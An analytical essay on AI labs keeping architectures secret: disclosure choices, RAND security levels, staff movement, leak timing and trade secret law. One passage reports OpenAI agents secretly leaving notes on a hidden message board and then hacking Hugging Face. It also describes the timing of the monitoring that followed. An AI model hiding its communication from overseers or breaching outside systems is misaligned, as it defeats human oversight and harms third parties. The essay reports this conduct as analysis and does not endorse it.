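Anthropic was also more cautious in public than in private about its speed. According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. The private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders who relied on the public version could easily have underestimated how fast the company was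 moving.

OpenAI published its loss curve less than three weeks after METR's report appeared, which looks like the opposite policy. Raschka called it rare transparency, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI chose which figures to release, whereas METR had seen a large part of Anthropic's internal data. Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve on the day of White's letter. Reuters reported that both companies have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets (described in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

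### Why developers publish at all

Pachocki says OpenAI made this choice because of the need for shared safety measures. The post proposes that all developers report pretraining loss, to give the industry a common way to track progress and, if necessary, pace it. A company can hardly ask its rivals to report their figures while keeping its own private.

Developers also publish to convince others that their models are safe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares them with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not the chemical steps for making the drug. An AI company could likewise publish the evidence behind a safety claim without the training recipe. The analogy works less well for claims about the company's research speed, because the evidence for those claims can itself help competitors.

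Regulation can require disclosure without publication. The EU's AI Act (2024) obliges developers of general-purpose models to document the architecture and the number of parameters, and to give regulators that documentation on request. Regulators must keep trade secrets confidential, so disclosure increases the number of people who know the design without revealing it to competitors.

Researchers themselves have stronger reasons to want methods published, since papers earn them credit that they can take to their next job. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports that DeepMind employees in London are increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on what they may say. Nolan cites figures from the data company Zeki that could suggest tighter publication rules have hurt recruitment. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers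 for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder points out that the decline coincided with the tighter rules.

The rules probably explain only a small part of the recent departures. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons, including cash-heavy offers from rivals, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Anthropic, which guards its methods closely, hired 22 people for each one who left in 2025. A laboratory that is doing well can evidently recruit researchers without letting them publish everything.

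So a company can meet most of these demands while keeping an architecture private. It can publish safety tests, loss curves and older methods, and give regulators the rest in confidence.

### What secrecy costs the company that keeps the secret

A company that hides a method gives up the improvements that outsiders would have made to it. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured a similar effect in 19 programming contests with 45,914 entries. Contestants wrote programs for NP-hard problems, which have no known exact method that stays fast as the problem grows. In the earlier contests everyone could see the leading entry immediately, but in later ones the organisers hid all entries for the first two days.

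Yin and Wang compared those two days with the same period in the fully open contests and with the open phase that followed in the same contest. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many record-setting entries over the same length of time.

Their explanation distinguishes two ways of trying to set a record. A contestant can start again with a new solution, or take the best existing one and change a single component until the whole improves, then move on to the next component. If every attempt were a fresh start of the same average quality, each of the first *n* would be equally likely to be the best, so the *n*th would set a record with probability 1/*n*. Refining the best solution gives better odds. In the model, the component being revised has had only about ln *n* attempts, so the chance of a record falls roughly as 1/ln *n*. Between the 100th attempt and the 1,000th, the chance of a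 record falls by 90% for fresh starts but by only about a third for refinements.

Hiding the best solution slows overall progress but helps whoever holds it. Yin and Wang found that in data-science competitions with hidden solutions, current record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly as 1/*n*. Some of that difference presumably reflects skill, since record holders tend to be better contestants.

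Applying the idea to AI, Yin and Wang expect open groups of developers to accumulate advances faster, and closed leaders to keep refining a design that others can overtake only with rarer leaps. The direction seems right, but the factor of 2.3 probably doesn't carry over. It is based on the number of records, regardless of their size, and seeing the leading entry encourages contestants to make many tiny adjustments. Contestants can also try variations easily, whereas only a few organisations can test a change to an AI model at full scale.

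A laboratory is also much less isolated than a lone contestant. Hundreds of researchers, and now large numbers of AI agents, can work on its best design, so ideas still circulate fairly freely inside the company. The laboratory can also read everything that universities and Chinese developers publish while revealing nothing in return, which contestants in a closed phase cannot do.

If a company publishes its architecture and outsiders improve it, rivals can use the improvements too, so the company's models get better without extending its lead. Keeping the architecture secret shortens the lead only if outsiders improve public designs faster than the company improves its own, and the company can't adapt their improvements.

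Suppose a secret architecture gives a company a tenfold advantage, and outsiders improve the public alternative threefold a year, which is Ho and colleagues' estimate for all algorithmic progress. Suppose also that the company improves its own design by only 1.2x a year, a pessimistic figure for a large laboratory. If the company can't use any of the public work, its advantage shrinks by a factor of 2.5 each year and disappears after two and a half years. If it can adapt enough of that work to gain another 1.7x a year, the advantage lasts about six years. In either case, a company that wants to stay ahead would do better to keep the architecture secret.

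## Keeping methods secret inside a company, and theft

A company that decides not to publish an architecture still has to explain it to the engineers who train and run its models. It can forbid copies of the model weights on laptops, which rules out many ways of stealing them through an employee's computer. It can't restrict the design in the same way, because people are still working on it and it is in their code, documents and memories.

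Some of the most valuable methods are very short. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in early 2025, Amodei, the company's chief executive, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's July 2026 framework describes the security needed to protect methods like these. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five classes of attacker and match each with a security level that should stop it.

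| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | How the company separates its secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | It doesn't |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Informal need-to-know sharing |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments that software enforces |
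| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| 5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers |

Insiders are in the third class because they already have access, although they have far less money than a syndicate. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. Even for level 5, the researchers say only that a company could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority state operations.

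The framework lists 44 ways to obtain a secret method. RAND had already identified 38 of them in its 2024 work on protecting weights. Five of the six new ones involve former employees, coaxing people into talking, or watching and listening. The sixth uses a company's own AI model as a source of leaks.

The researchers consulted 20 experts, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts worried most about spying through people, including employees who give something away by accident. They also thought even amateurs could use several of the routes, because these depend more on the company's mistakes, such as exposed passwords, than on the attacker's skill. Only one of the 20 listed AI research as an area of expertise, so their ratings are better evidence about how secrets leak than about how much secrecy slows research.

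### Compartments in daily work

The framework's central principle is compartmentalization, which means the company divides its secrets so that each employee knows only what the job requires and one breach exposes only some of the secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the team that owns the recipe, and its leader sends her a summary.

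At level 3, each team's secrets have a codename and a list of people who may see them. A researcher on the list for a recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a channel that logs every transfer. Researchers can work only on company devices and can't plug in USB drives. Software monitors staff for unusual behaviour and may also block screenshots.

At level 4, two people have to approve Dr. Chen's request. The company puts a hidden mark in each copy of the summary to trace leaks. She can't use an outside company's AI coding assistant or work from a hotel. She needs permission for foreign travel, must report relationships that could expose her to pressure, and goes through a security check when she leaves a secure area.

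At level 5, she doesn't even know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who may not see the technical content. Two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it by hand from one isolated building to another. Nobody works on secret methods from home, and some staff may have to live on site. Access may also depend on a national security clearance, which would exclude many of the foreign researchers American laboratories rely on.

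RAND gives no figure for how much these measures slow research. It describes the burden as minimal at levels 1 and 2 and noticeable at level 3, and says levels 4 and 5 would change how the whole organisation works. The experts mostly agreed that strict security is costly and that strong attackers make it necessary, but they disagreed about whether it is worth it. Secure buildings and staff vetting can take years to set up, so a company has to start before it makes a major discovery.

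Dr. Chen's case is easier than a new architecture because she needs only a result, whereas the engineers who write the code to train and run a new architecture need the design itself. A company could still hide the design from people who work on data, products or testing, since they can treat the model as a box that turns text into predictions. Fewer people, perhaps far fewer, would then know the secret. But if the central idea is simple, one talkative engineer could give most of it away.

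### What laboratories have done

Anthropic had compartments of this kind by 2023. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company had architectural innovations it called "compute multipliers" because they had the same effect as extra compute. He said it told employees about each one only if they needed to know, so very few people could leak all of them, though more could leak one. He added that he could guarantee a company of 1,000 people where everyone knew every secret would have both a leaker and a spy. He admitted that a state would succeed in stealing Claude 2's weights if it made that its top priority.

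OpenAI calls its internal secrecy system "information tenting". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, employees could discuss o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, only with colleagues who had clearance for the project. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but doesn't say by how much.

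Outside the tents, OpenAI seems to have been much more open. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the company's practices, who said a single repository held most of its code. Anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. This is close to RAND's level 1, where any employee can read any team's files. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one lacks critical details of its models.

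The shared repository was not especially hard to reach from outside, either. In *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, Plumb (2026) reports that security researchers got into it in less than three days, then stopped without reading the source code. By then OpenAI had already begun to change its approach. One of AsiaOne's sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026, which took considerable engineering time away from production.

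*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a *Financial Times* investigation found similar efforts at other companies. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community to monitor its own staff, and it warned investors that people using false identities apply for its jobs. On this evidence, the leading laboratories have adopted parts of levels 2 and 3 but are well short of level 4.

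Competition helps to explain why they haven't gone further. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", AsiaOne reports. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives told two worried employees that tests had to move quickly so models could be released on time. That dispute was about containing AI models rather than protecting methods, but it involved the same pressure to move quickly.

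A company can also lose staff by enforcing strict rules. In October 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for state-level protection

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that companies needed state-level security for their algorithmic secrets years before they needed it for weights. In his view, stealing GPT-4's weights would do China little good without the methods used to produce them. But labs were already working on methods, such as new forms of reinforcement learning, that much more powerful systems would use, and a thief could apply those to every later model.

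He expected the secrets to become as useful as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless their security became much better. But he thought companies could protect the secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need the implementation details of any one breakthrough, and some trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour.

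The 24 months ended in mid-2026, and the prediction looks partly right. OpenAI released o1, which it had guarded closely, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with a paper explaining how it worked. So a Chinese company did quickly acquire a major new method, but there is no public evidence of theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the concept of reasoning models as an example of something outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. About two months after R1's release, Amodei told CFR that DeepSeek was producing the same kind of engineering innovations as the leading American companies.

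This is only weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's view, since the public might never learn of a successful theft. But it suggests that better security would have gained less time than he expected. Limiting which OpenAI employees knew about o1 couldn't hide its basic idea once people were using it.

### Whether the secrets are worth stealing

A sceptic could say that laboratories have few secrets worth this much trouble. In the MIT comparison of 809 models, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods give an advantage for only weeks, and a thief still needs the means to use what it steals.

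The sceptic's case is weaker when the thief is further behind. The same study put OpenAI's efficiency at a little over four times DeepSeek's, equivalent to a lead of six or seven months. A fourfold gain would also make up for having only a quarter of the compute, which matters to Chinese developers because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. But the figure covers everything OpenAI did better, including its data and engineering, and no single theft would obtain all of that. It is also well below Aschenbrenner's 10 to 100, although the study covers only the period up to March 2025 and he was writing about the future.

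The case for strict security therefore depends heavily on rare, large discoveries. Aschenbrenner conceded that a 10% slowdown might hurt a single laboratory competing with others, but thought the country would still gain if every laboratory accepted it. A rough calculation shows how both could be true. If security slows research by 10%, progress in algorithms falls from threefold a year to about 2.7-fold (3^0.9). At the usual fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute, the company loses about half a month of its lead every year.

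The benefit of security to a company depends on how likely the company is to find something big. The history of the transformer suggested a chance of roughly 10% a year that somebody finds another architecture of that importance. If the finder is equally likely to be any of three American laboratories, each has a chance of about 3%. A tenfold architecture is worth about ten months. Even if a foreign rival would otherwise be certain to steal it, perfect security gives each laboratory an expected benefit of only 0.3 months a year, which is too little to justify it. The expected benefit to the United States is one month a year, because the country gains whichever laboratory makes the discovery.

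These inputs are guesses, and a bigger discovery or a few valuable ordinary secrets could make security worthwhile for a single company too. Imperfect security would make it less worthwhile. Still, the calculation somewhat supports Aschenbrenner's view that companies on their own will underinvest in security. Amodei also asked for more government help defending companies against industrial espionage.

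### How AI agents change the problem

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could make a secret architecture easier to keep. A handful of people could understand the whole design while agents write and test most of the code, which would leave fewer employees able to take the design to a rival or reveal it in conversation. A company can log everything an agent reads, give it only the information its task requires, and delete its working memory afterwards. Agents could also make compartments less of a nuisance, because an agent with access to the secret recipe could write Dr. Chen's summary in minutes.

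But agents need access to the code they work on, and companies often give them more than that. Shared repositories don't isolate projects from one another, as Plumb points out, and coding agents can have broad, long-lasting access. An intruder who takes over one employee's agent may be able to reach far more than that employee would ever open. The size and complexity of OpenAI's shared repository may once have deterred some attackers, according to AsiaOne, but AI agents can now search through it.

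Employees can misuse these tools too. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Those documents were not about model design, but an assistant that can search everything could find technical secrets just as easily.

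Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal assistants may reveal secrets to employees who aren't allowed to see them. A model trained on secret documents may also repeat them, so under the framework, companies at level 2 or above should keep such models inside the same security boundary as the secrets. Training a model on an AI developer's internal code and research notes would probably make it a better research assistant, but the company then couldn't safely sell it to the public.

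Agents may also pass information to one another without being asked. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes for months on a message board employees didn't know about before they hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Access lists for human staff would not stop a secret from moving between compartments this way.

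OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. The new system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the run. That may be fast enough to stop an experiment that is going wrong, but it is too slow to protect an architecture that an agent could describe in one short message. A company would therefore also have to control what its agents can send and to whom.

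Forlini reports that the new safeguards add about 20% to the compute that parts of training require. If they applied to all training, they would shorten a lead by less than a month. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August. A company whose architecture gave it a tenfold advantage could easily absorb the extra compute, but a few long pauses would use up much of its ten-month lead.

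## Staff movement

Compartmentalizing research limits how many people know a secret architecture, but any of those people can resign and join a rival. Even after the company cancels their passwords and takes back their laptops, they will remember how the architecture works.

The central idea is the easiest part of a breakthrough for departing staff to take with them, and a rival that has already thought of it may only need to hear that it works at scale. Knowing what failed is also valuable. If a laboratory has 20 plausible designs, one of which works, and tests them in random order, it will need 10.5 tests on average to find it. A new hire who can rule out ten of the failures cuts that average to 5.5 without revealing the design that works.

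Tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up from practice, is the hardest kind to write down. For a new architecture, it might include which settings keep a large training run stable, what early signs of trouble look like, and which of the code's many oddities matter.

### The laser that nobody could build from papers

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968, after others had assured its inventors that the principle couldn't work. The design stayed classified until it was announced in 1970. After that, anyone who had built the simple version could make another in a few days, but newcomers found it much harder.

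Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories and later at the North American ones that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even when those included internal reports. Everyone who succeeded had learned from a laboratory that already had one. Of the 12 transfers of knowledge he mapped, four involved someone moving for a long period, and the rest relied on visits and phone calls.

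In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave an example of what the papers left out. The wire from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance, which slows changes in the current. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor near the electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench, and their lasers didn't work.

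Even personal contact didn't always help, because the laboratories with working lasers didn't fully understand them. One of them passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to machine them that precisely found it impossible, while an American one successfully used lengths of aluminium banister rail. A researcher who changes jobs may likewise bring some mistaken beliefs along with the know-how.

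A lack of tacit knowledge can hold people back for decades. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), Collins partly blames it for the 20 years that Western scientists took to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire.

AI developers don't let competitors' engineers watch their training runs, so they acquire each other's tacit knowledge mainly by hiring. But tacit knowledge is probably less important in AI than in building lasers. Code specifies every operation and can be copied exactly, whereas two lasers built from the same drawing can differ. Other companies also built transformers from Google's published description. Tacit knowledge should matter most when a rival has to adapt a design to its own chips and data, or train it at a size nobody has described. Even a rival that steals the code may still need someone who can do that work.

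### How often researchers change laboratories

Nolan reports some of the best recent figures, which come from the data company Zeki. They cover 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies and rely on public information from August 2026. Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the previous year, 60% went to three competitors (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI).

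Zeki also reports that in 2025 Meta hired three people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7, and Anthropic hired 22. These ratios make fast-growing companies look better at keeping people than they are, because a company that doubles its staff will have a high ratio even if a lot of people leave.

Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. If a company starts the year with *N* researchers and engineers, grows by a fraction *g*, and hires *R* people for each one who leaves, then *gN*/(*R* − 1) people leave that year. Zeki puts annual growth at 97% for OpenAI and 152% for Anthropic. With these rates, the formula gives annual departures of about 14% of average headcount at OpenAI and 4% at Anthropic. These percentages are approximate because the growth rates are averages over several years.

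As a separate check, the 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, lists 29 authors, 13 of whom have since left the company, or about 11% a year. If 60% of leavers at every laboratory go to leading rivals, as they do at DeepMind, then between 2.5% and 8% of a laboratory's researchers join a leading rival each year.

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers AI jobs across the economy from 2010 to 2022. The tenth of firms that hired the most took 73% of the AI workers who changed firms in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. But in the United States, about 73% of the firms at the centre of this hiring network were still there a year later, compared with about 90% for other kinds of work. The researchers think that these workers take know-how with them, though they can't observe this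 directly in job records. Their data also include AI staff at companies such as Walmart, who are unlikely to know a frontier laboratory's secrets.

### What can be traced to particular moves

Meta's recruitment in 2025 looks like the clearest attempt to acquire rivals' knowledge by hiring their staff. Fortune (2025) reported that more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined its AI unit within two months. One was Shengjia Zhao, who had been among the 20-odd "foundational researchers" on o1 and became chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence group. Mark Zuckerberg listed what the recruits had built elsewhere in a memo that Fortune published. The recruits in the memo included Jack Rae, who had been technical lead for pretraining on Google's Gemini.

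About nine months later, Meta announced in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it had rebuilt its pretraining, changing the architecture, optimisation and data, and could now match its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute.

The tenfold gain over Maverick includes a year of ordinary progress in methods, because Maverick was a year old by then. Such progress is threefold to sixfold a year, which leaves a factor of roughly two or three that the recruits might explain. The MIT comparison also put Meta 31 times behind OpenAI in efficiency among large models, and experienced people could have closed much of that gap with general skill and published methods. The timing fits a transfer of secrets, but Meta doesn't say what any recruit contributed. The researchers who had worked on o1 probably brought know-how more than a secret idea, because DeepSeek had already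 explained publicly how to train a reasoning model.

Even less is public about what Noam Shazeer took to OpenAI. Shazeer co-wrote the transformer paper, left Google, and returned when the company paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of the team at his start-up, Character.AI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* notes that he left again less than two years later. As co-lead of Gemini, he presumably knew most of Google's important methods. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company has learned any of them from him. He could also be very useful there without revealing anything, by judging well which experiments to run.

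Other researchers leave to look for a new architecture themselves. Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 and founded Core Automation, which is seeking architectures that scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. His co-founder, Rohan Anil, had helped lead Gemini's pretraining.

According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), Tworek wants a model that keeps learning after its release. Today's models can use new information during a conversation but don't retain it, and retraining them on it can make them lose older skills. Anil also thinks transformers do too few sequential steps of calculation, usually a hundred layers or fewer, and have to make up for this by writing out long chains of reasoning.

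The founders haven't shown any results from a new architecture, and nothing public suggests they took one with them. But Tworek did bring a view about what doesn't work. He once expected large-scale reinforcement learning to produce human-level AI by 2025, helped OpenAI try it, and now believes it isn't enough. Axios (2026) reports that the company is seeking up to $500 million and has also hired from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its staff probably know about many failed experiments at all three laboratories.

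A departure like this can also deprive a laboratory of a discovery it hasn't made yet, if the people most likely to make it leave. Google kept a stake in one such group when its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other senior researchers left to start Discovery Loop. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google agreed to invest and to provide computing.

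### How much an insider knows

In *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders discuss how much inside knowledge is worth. Buck compared having a job at a frontier AI company with having a crystal ball that shows what he would otherwise know *n* months from now. He guessed that the two would be equally informative for someone trying to make AI go well if *n* were 2.5, which is close to the median view of the company staff he asked. Buck is an unusually well-connected outsider who already hears rumours and the occasional real leak, so most people would gain more from the job than he would.

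Buck ranked architecture and algorithms last among three areas of inside knowledge, behind safety practices and model capabilities. He doesn't think companies have much "secret sauce", since open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite having less compute and worse data. He also thinks he might learn little about safety from even a big architectural secret. No publicly known architectural change since the first GPT model seems to him important for understanding alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

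A competitor would rank these things differently, because it wants efficiency whether or not the method matters for safety. The comparison with open models is also weaker than it looks because, as Buck and Anders acknowledge, many open models probably learned from the outputs of closed ones. The methods of open-model developers may therefore be further behind than their models' test scores are. For both reasons, 2.5 months is a poor estimate of how far one new employee could advance a rival.

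Their examples of past secrets are more helpful. Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew its method for training models to reason. If so, an important secret lasted most of a year in an industry where people often change jobs.

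Buck expects the insider's advantage to shrink at first, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after training them. The advantage could grow again if one company's AI systems speed up its research so much that it gets well ahead. That company could delay releases without losing its lead, and gossip might stop. Each month of inside knowledge would also cover more progress than it does now.

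### Why people stay

The owner of a secret can pay people to stay, but a rival has an advantage in the bidding because it needs only one insider. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered a signing bonus of as much as $100 million, according to VCPost's *Mark Zuckerberg Unveils 'Meta Superintelligence Labs' Led by Alexandr Wang* (2025). That would be cheap for a method that cut training costs tenfold, since a rival could get the result of a $1 billion training run for $100 million and save $900 million on the first run alone. The owner would have to match such offers for everyone who knew the secret, which would cost $1 billion for ten people and $10 billion for 100.

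Shares are a cheaper way to keep staff while a company's value is rising quickly. Shares in OpenAI and Anthropic drew people from DeepMind, and presumably also discouraged the two companies' existing staff from leaving. They may work less well once staff can sell them.

Loyalty seems to matter too, though it is hard to measure. Altman was confident that OpenAI's staff would stay because of their work, but several prominent researchers left for Meta around the same time. Anthropic's low rate of departures may reflect a shared commitment to safety, but it may also be low because many of its employees joined only recently.

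A small team has fewer people who could leave, and they may feel more attached to it, but each of them knows more. CTech reports that Safe Superintelligence, a start-up Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, refused a takeover by Meta. Meta then hired Daniel Gross, one of the start-up's co-founders.

### How long a secret might last

A simple model shows how much depends on the number of insiders. Suppose each of *n* insiders has a yearly chance *m* of joining a leading rival, independently of the others, and a fraction *p* of those who move pass on enough for the rival to use the secret. The average time until the first leak is then 1/(*n* × *m* × *p*) years. With *m* at 5%, near the middle of the range from the Zeki figures, the averages are:

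| Insiders | Everyone who moves passes it on | One in three does | One in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 years | 6 years | 20 years |
| 100 | 10 weeks | 7 months | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 1 week | 3 weeks | 10 weeks |

Luck greatly affects how long a secret lasts, and half of all secrets would leak within about 70% of the average time. The value of *p* is a guess, but it is probably high for a hint that a certain kind of design works and lower for the full details.

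The model is consistent with the history of o1. For a project with about 20 main researchers, it predicts one move to a leading rival each year. OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, and Zhao joined Meta about nine months after its release. But other employees must have known something about o1, and a single case can't confirm much.

People often move together. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta signed four OpenAI researchers on the same day. If insiders always left in groups of four, the first departure would take four times as long on average, but the rival would get a team with much of the tacit knowledge as well as the idea.

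Other considerations suggest the estimates are too long. Rivals aim their offers at the people who know the most, so the chance that a key insider moves could be far higher than 5%. At 20%, every time in the table would be a quarter as long. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that the most technically important people rarely stay anywhere for long, citing Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI after two to four years. That example exaggerates the turnover, since it includes only people who left. Insiders can also leak a secret without changing jobs. Buck says he often hears good gossip about one AI company from friends at another.

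Having 100 insiders is plausible for an architecture in everyday use at a large laboratory, and the middle column gives about seven months before a usable leak. A rival might then need another five or six months to test the design and train a large model with it, so the leader would have the architecture to itself for about a year. A company that kept the details to ten people would be more likely to lose its lead in some other way, while one that told 1,000 should assume that a competitor will hear about the design within weeks.

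## Trade secret law, non-competes and patents

When an engineer who knows a secret architecture resigns, the law gives the company some protection against rivals using it. Trade secret law lets the company sue anyone who takes or uses the secret improperly. A non-compete clause in the engineer's contract can delay the move to a rival. A patent can stop everyone else from using the design, but the company has to publish the design to get one.

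Suppose a company in San Francisco has found a new attention mechanism that cuts training compute tenfold. The idea can be explained on one page. A hundred employees know it, and one of them has just accepted a job at a competitor.

### What trade secret law protects

Since 2016 American companies have been able to sue under a federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act. The company would have to prove that:

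- the mechanism is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means;
- the company took reasonable measures to keep it secret;
- the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it through improper means, such as theft, bribery or breaking a duty of confidentiality.

A tenfold saving clearly has economic value. The second element requires security to be reasonable, though not perfect, and the company could point to measures like those xAI listed in its 2025 suit against OpenAI. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, xAI limited access to its model code, monitored unusual downloads and had staff sign confidentiality agreements. A company that let every employee read the design would have a weaker case.

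Trade secret law can protect both the idea itself and the failed experiments behind it, whereas copyright would protect only the code that implements the idea. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted in some form, gives the example of costly research proving that a process doesn't work. But a rival that avoids repeating the failed experiments leaves almost no evidence that it used the secret.

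If the company wins, a court can order the rival to stop using the mechanism and award damages for the company's losses and the rival's gains, plus up to twice that amount if the rival acted wilfully and maliciously. The uniform act also lets a court extend an injunction after a secret becomes public, for long enough to cancel the rival's head start, so a court could in principle restore the months of lead the company lost.

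### What rivals can do lawfully

The federal act expressly excludes independent discovery and reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. If a competitor's researchers find the same attention mechanism a week later, they can use it or publish it. They can also try to work it out from the company's public model, unless they have agreed to terms of use that forbid this.

A design that is easy to work out may not qualify as a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered this rule in July 2026 in *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC*. Comet makes components for chip-making machines. In February 2018, three of its senior engineers left and took thousands of confidential files to XP Power. They gave XP complete designs for its new products within nine days. A jury awarded Comet $40 million, and the trial judge permanently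 barred XP from using the secrets.

The appeals court threw out the award and the ban and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told the jury that XP had to prove the secrets were readily ascertainable. That is the rule under California law, but Comet had dropped its state claims, and federal law requires the owner to prove that the secrets were not readily ascertainable. More than eight years after the engineers left, Comet still has no final judgment. OpenAI released its first GPT model four months after they left, so those years cover almost the whole history of GPT models.

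### Proving that an idea changed hands

Comet had unusually good evidence. While still at Comet, one of the engineers had offered XP's headhunter a team with a ready-made design, and the headhunter recorded the call and sent the recording to XP's chief executive. An engineer who remembers a one-page idea can explain it to new colleagues in an unrecorded conversation, without copying any files.

Under a doctrine called inevitable disclosure, courts in some states can block an employee's move to a competitor before any secret leaks. The owner argues that the new job is so similar to the old one that the employee can't help using the secret. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker for about five months. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, rejects the doctrine. The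 federal act also forbids judges to restrict someone's employment merely because of what they know.

The company would therefore need evidence that the rival had acquired or used the mechanism. Beck Reed Riden, a Boston law firm, describes how owners have found such evidence for other products. In one case, a competitor's software had the same odd bugs as the original. In another, the self-driving car company WeRide won a preliminary injunction against a start-up founded by its former chief executive. The start-up had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day, which WeRide's expert considered impossible without copying.

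Neither kind of evidence would help much here. The rival could write its own code for the mechanism, which would share none of the company's bugs. The five or six months it might need for testing and training would look like a normal pace for AI research. The improvement in its next model wouldn't stand out either, because other developers' models would also be improving.

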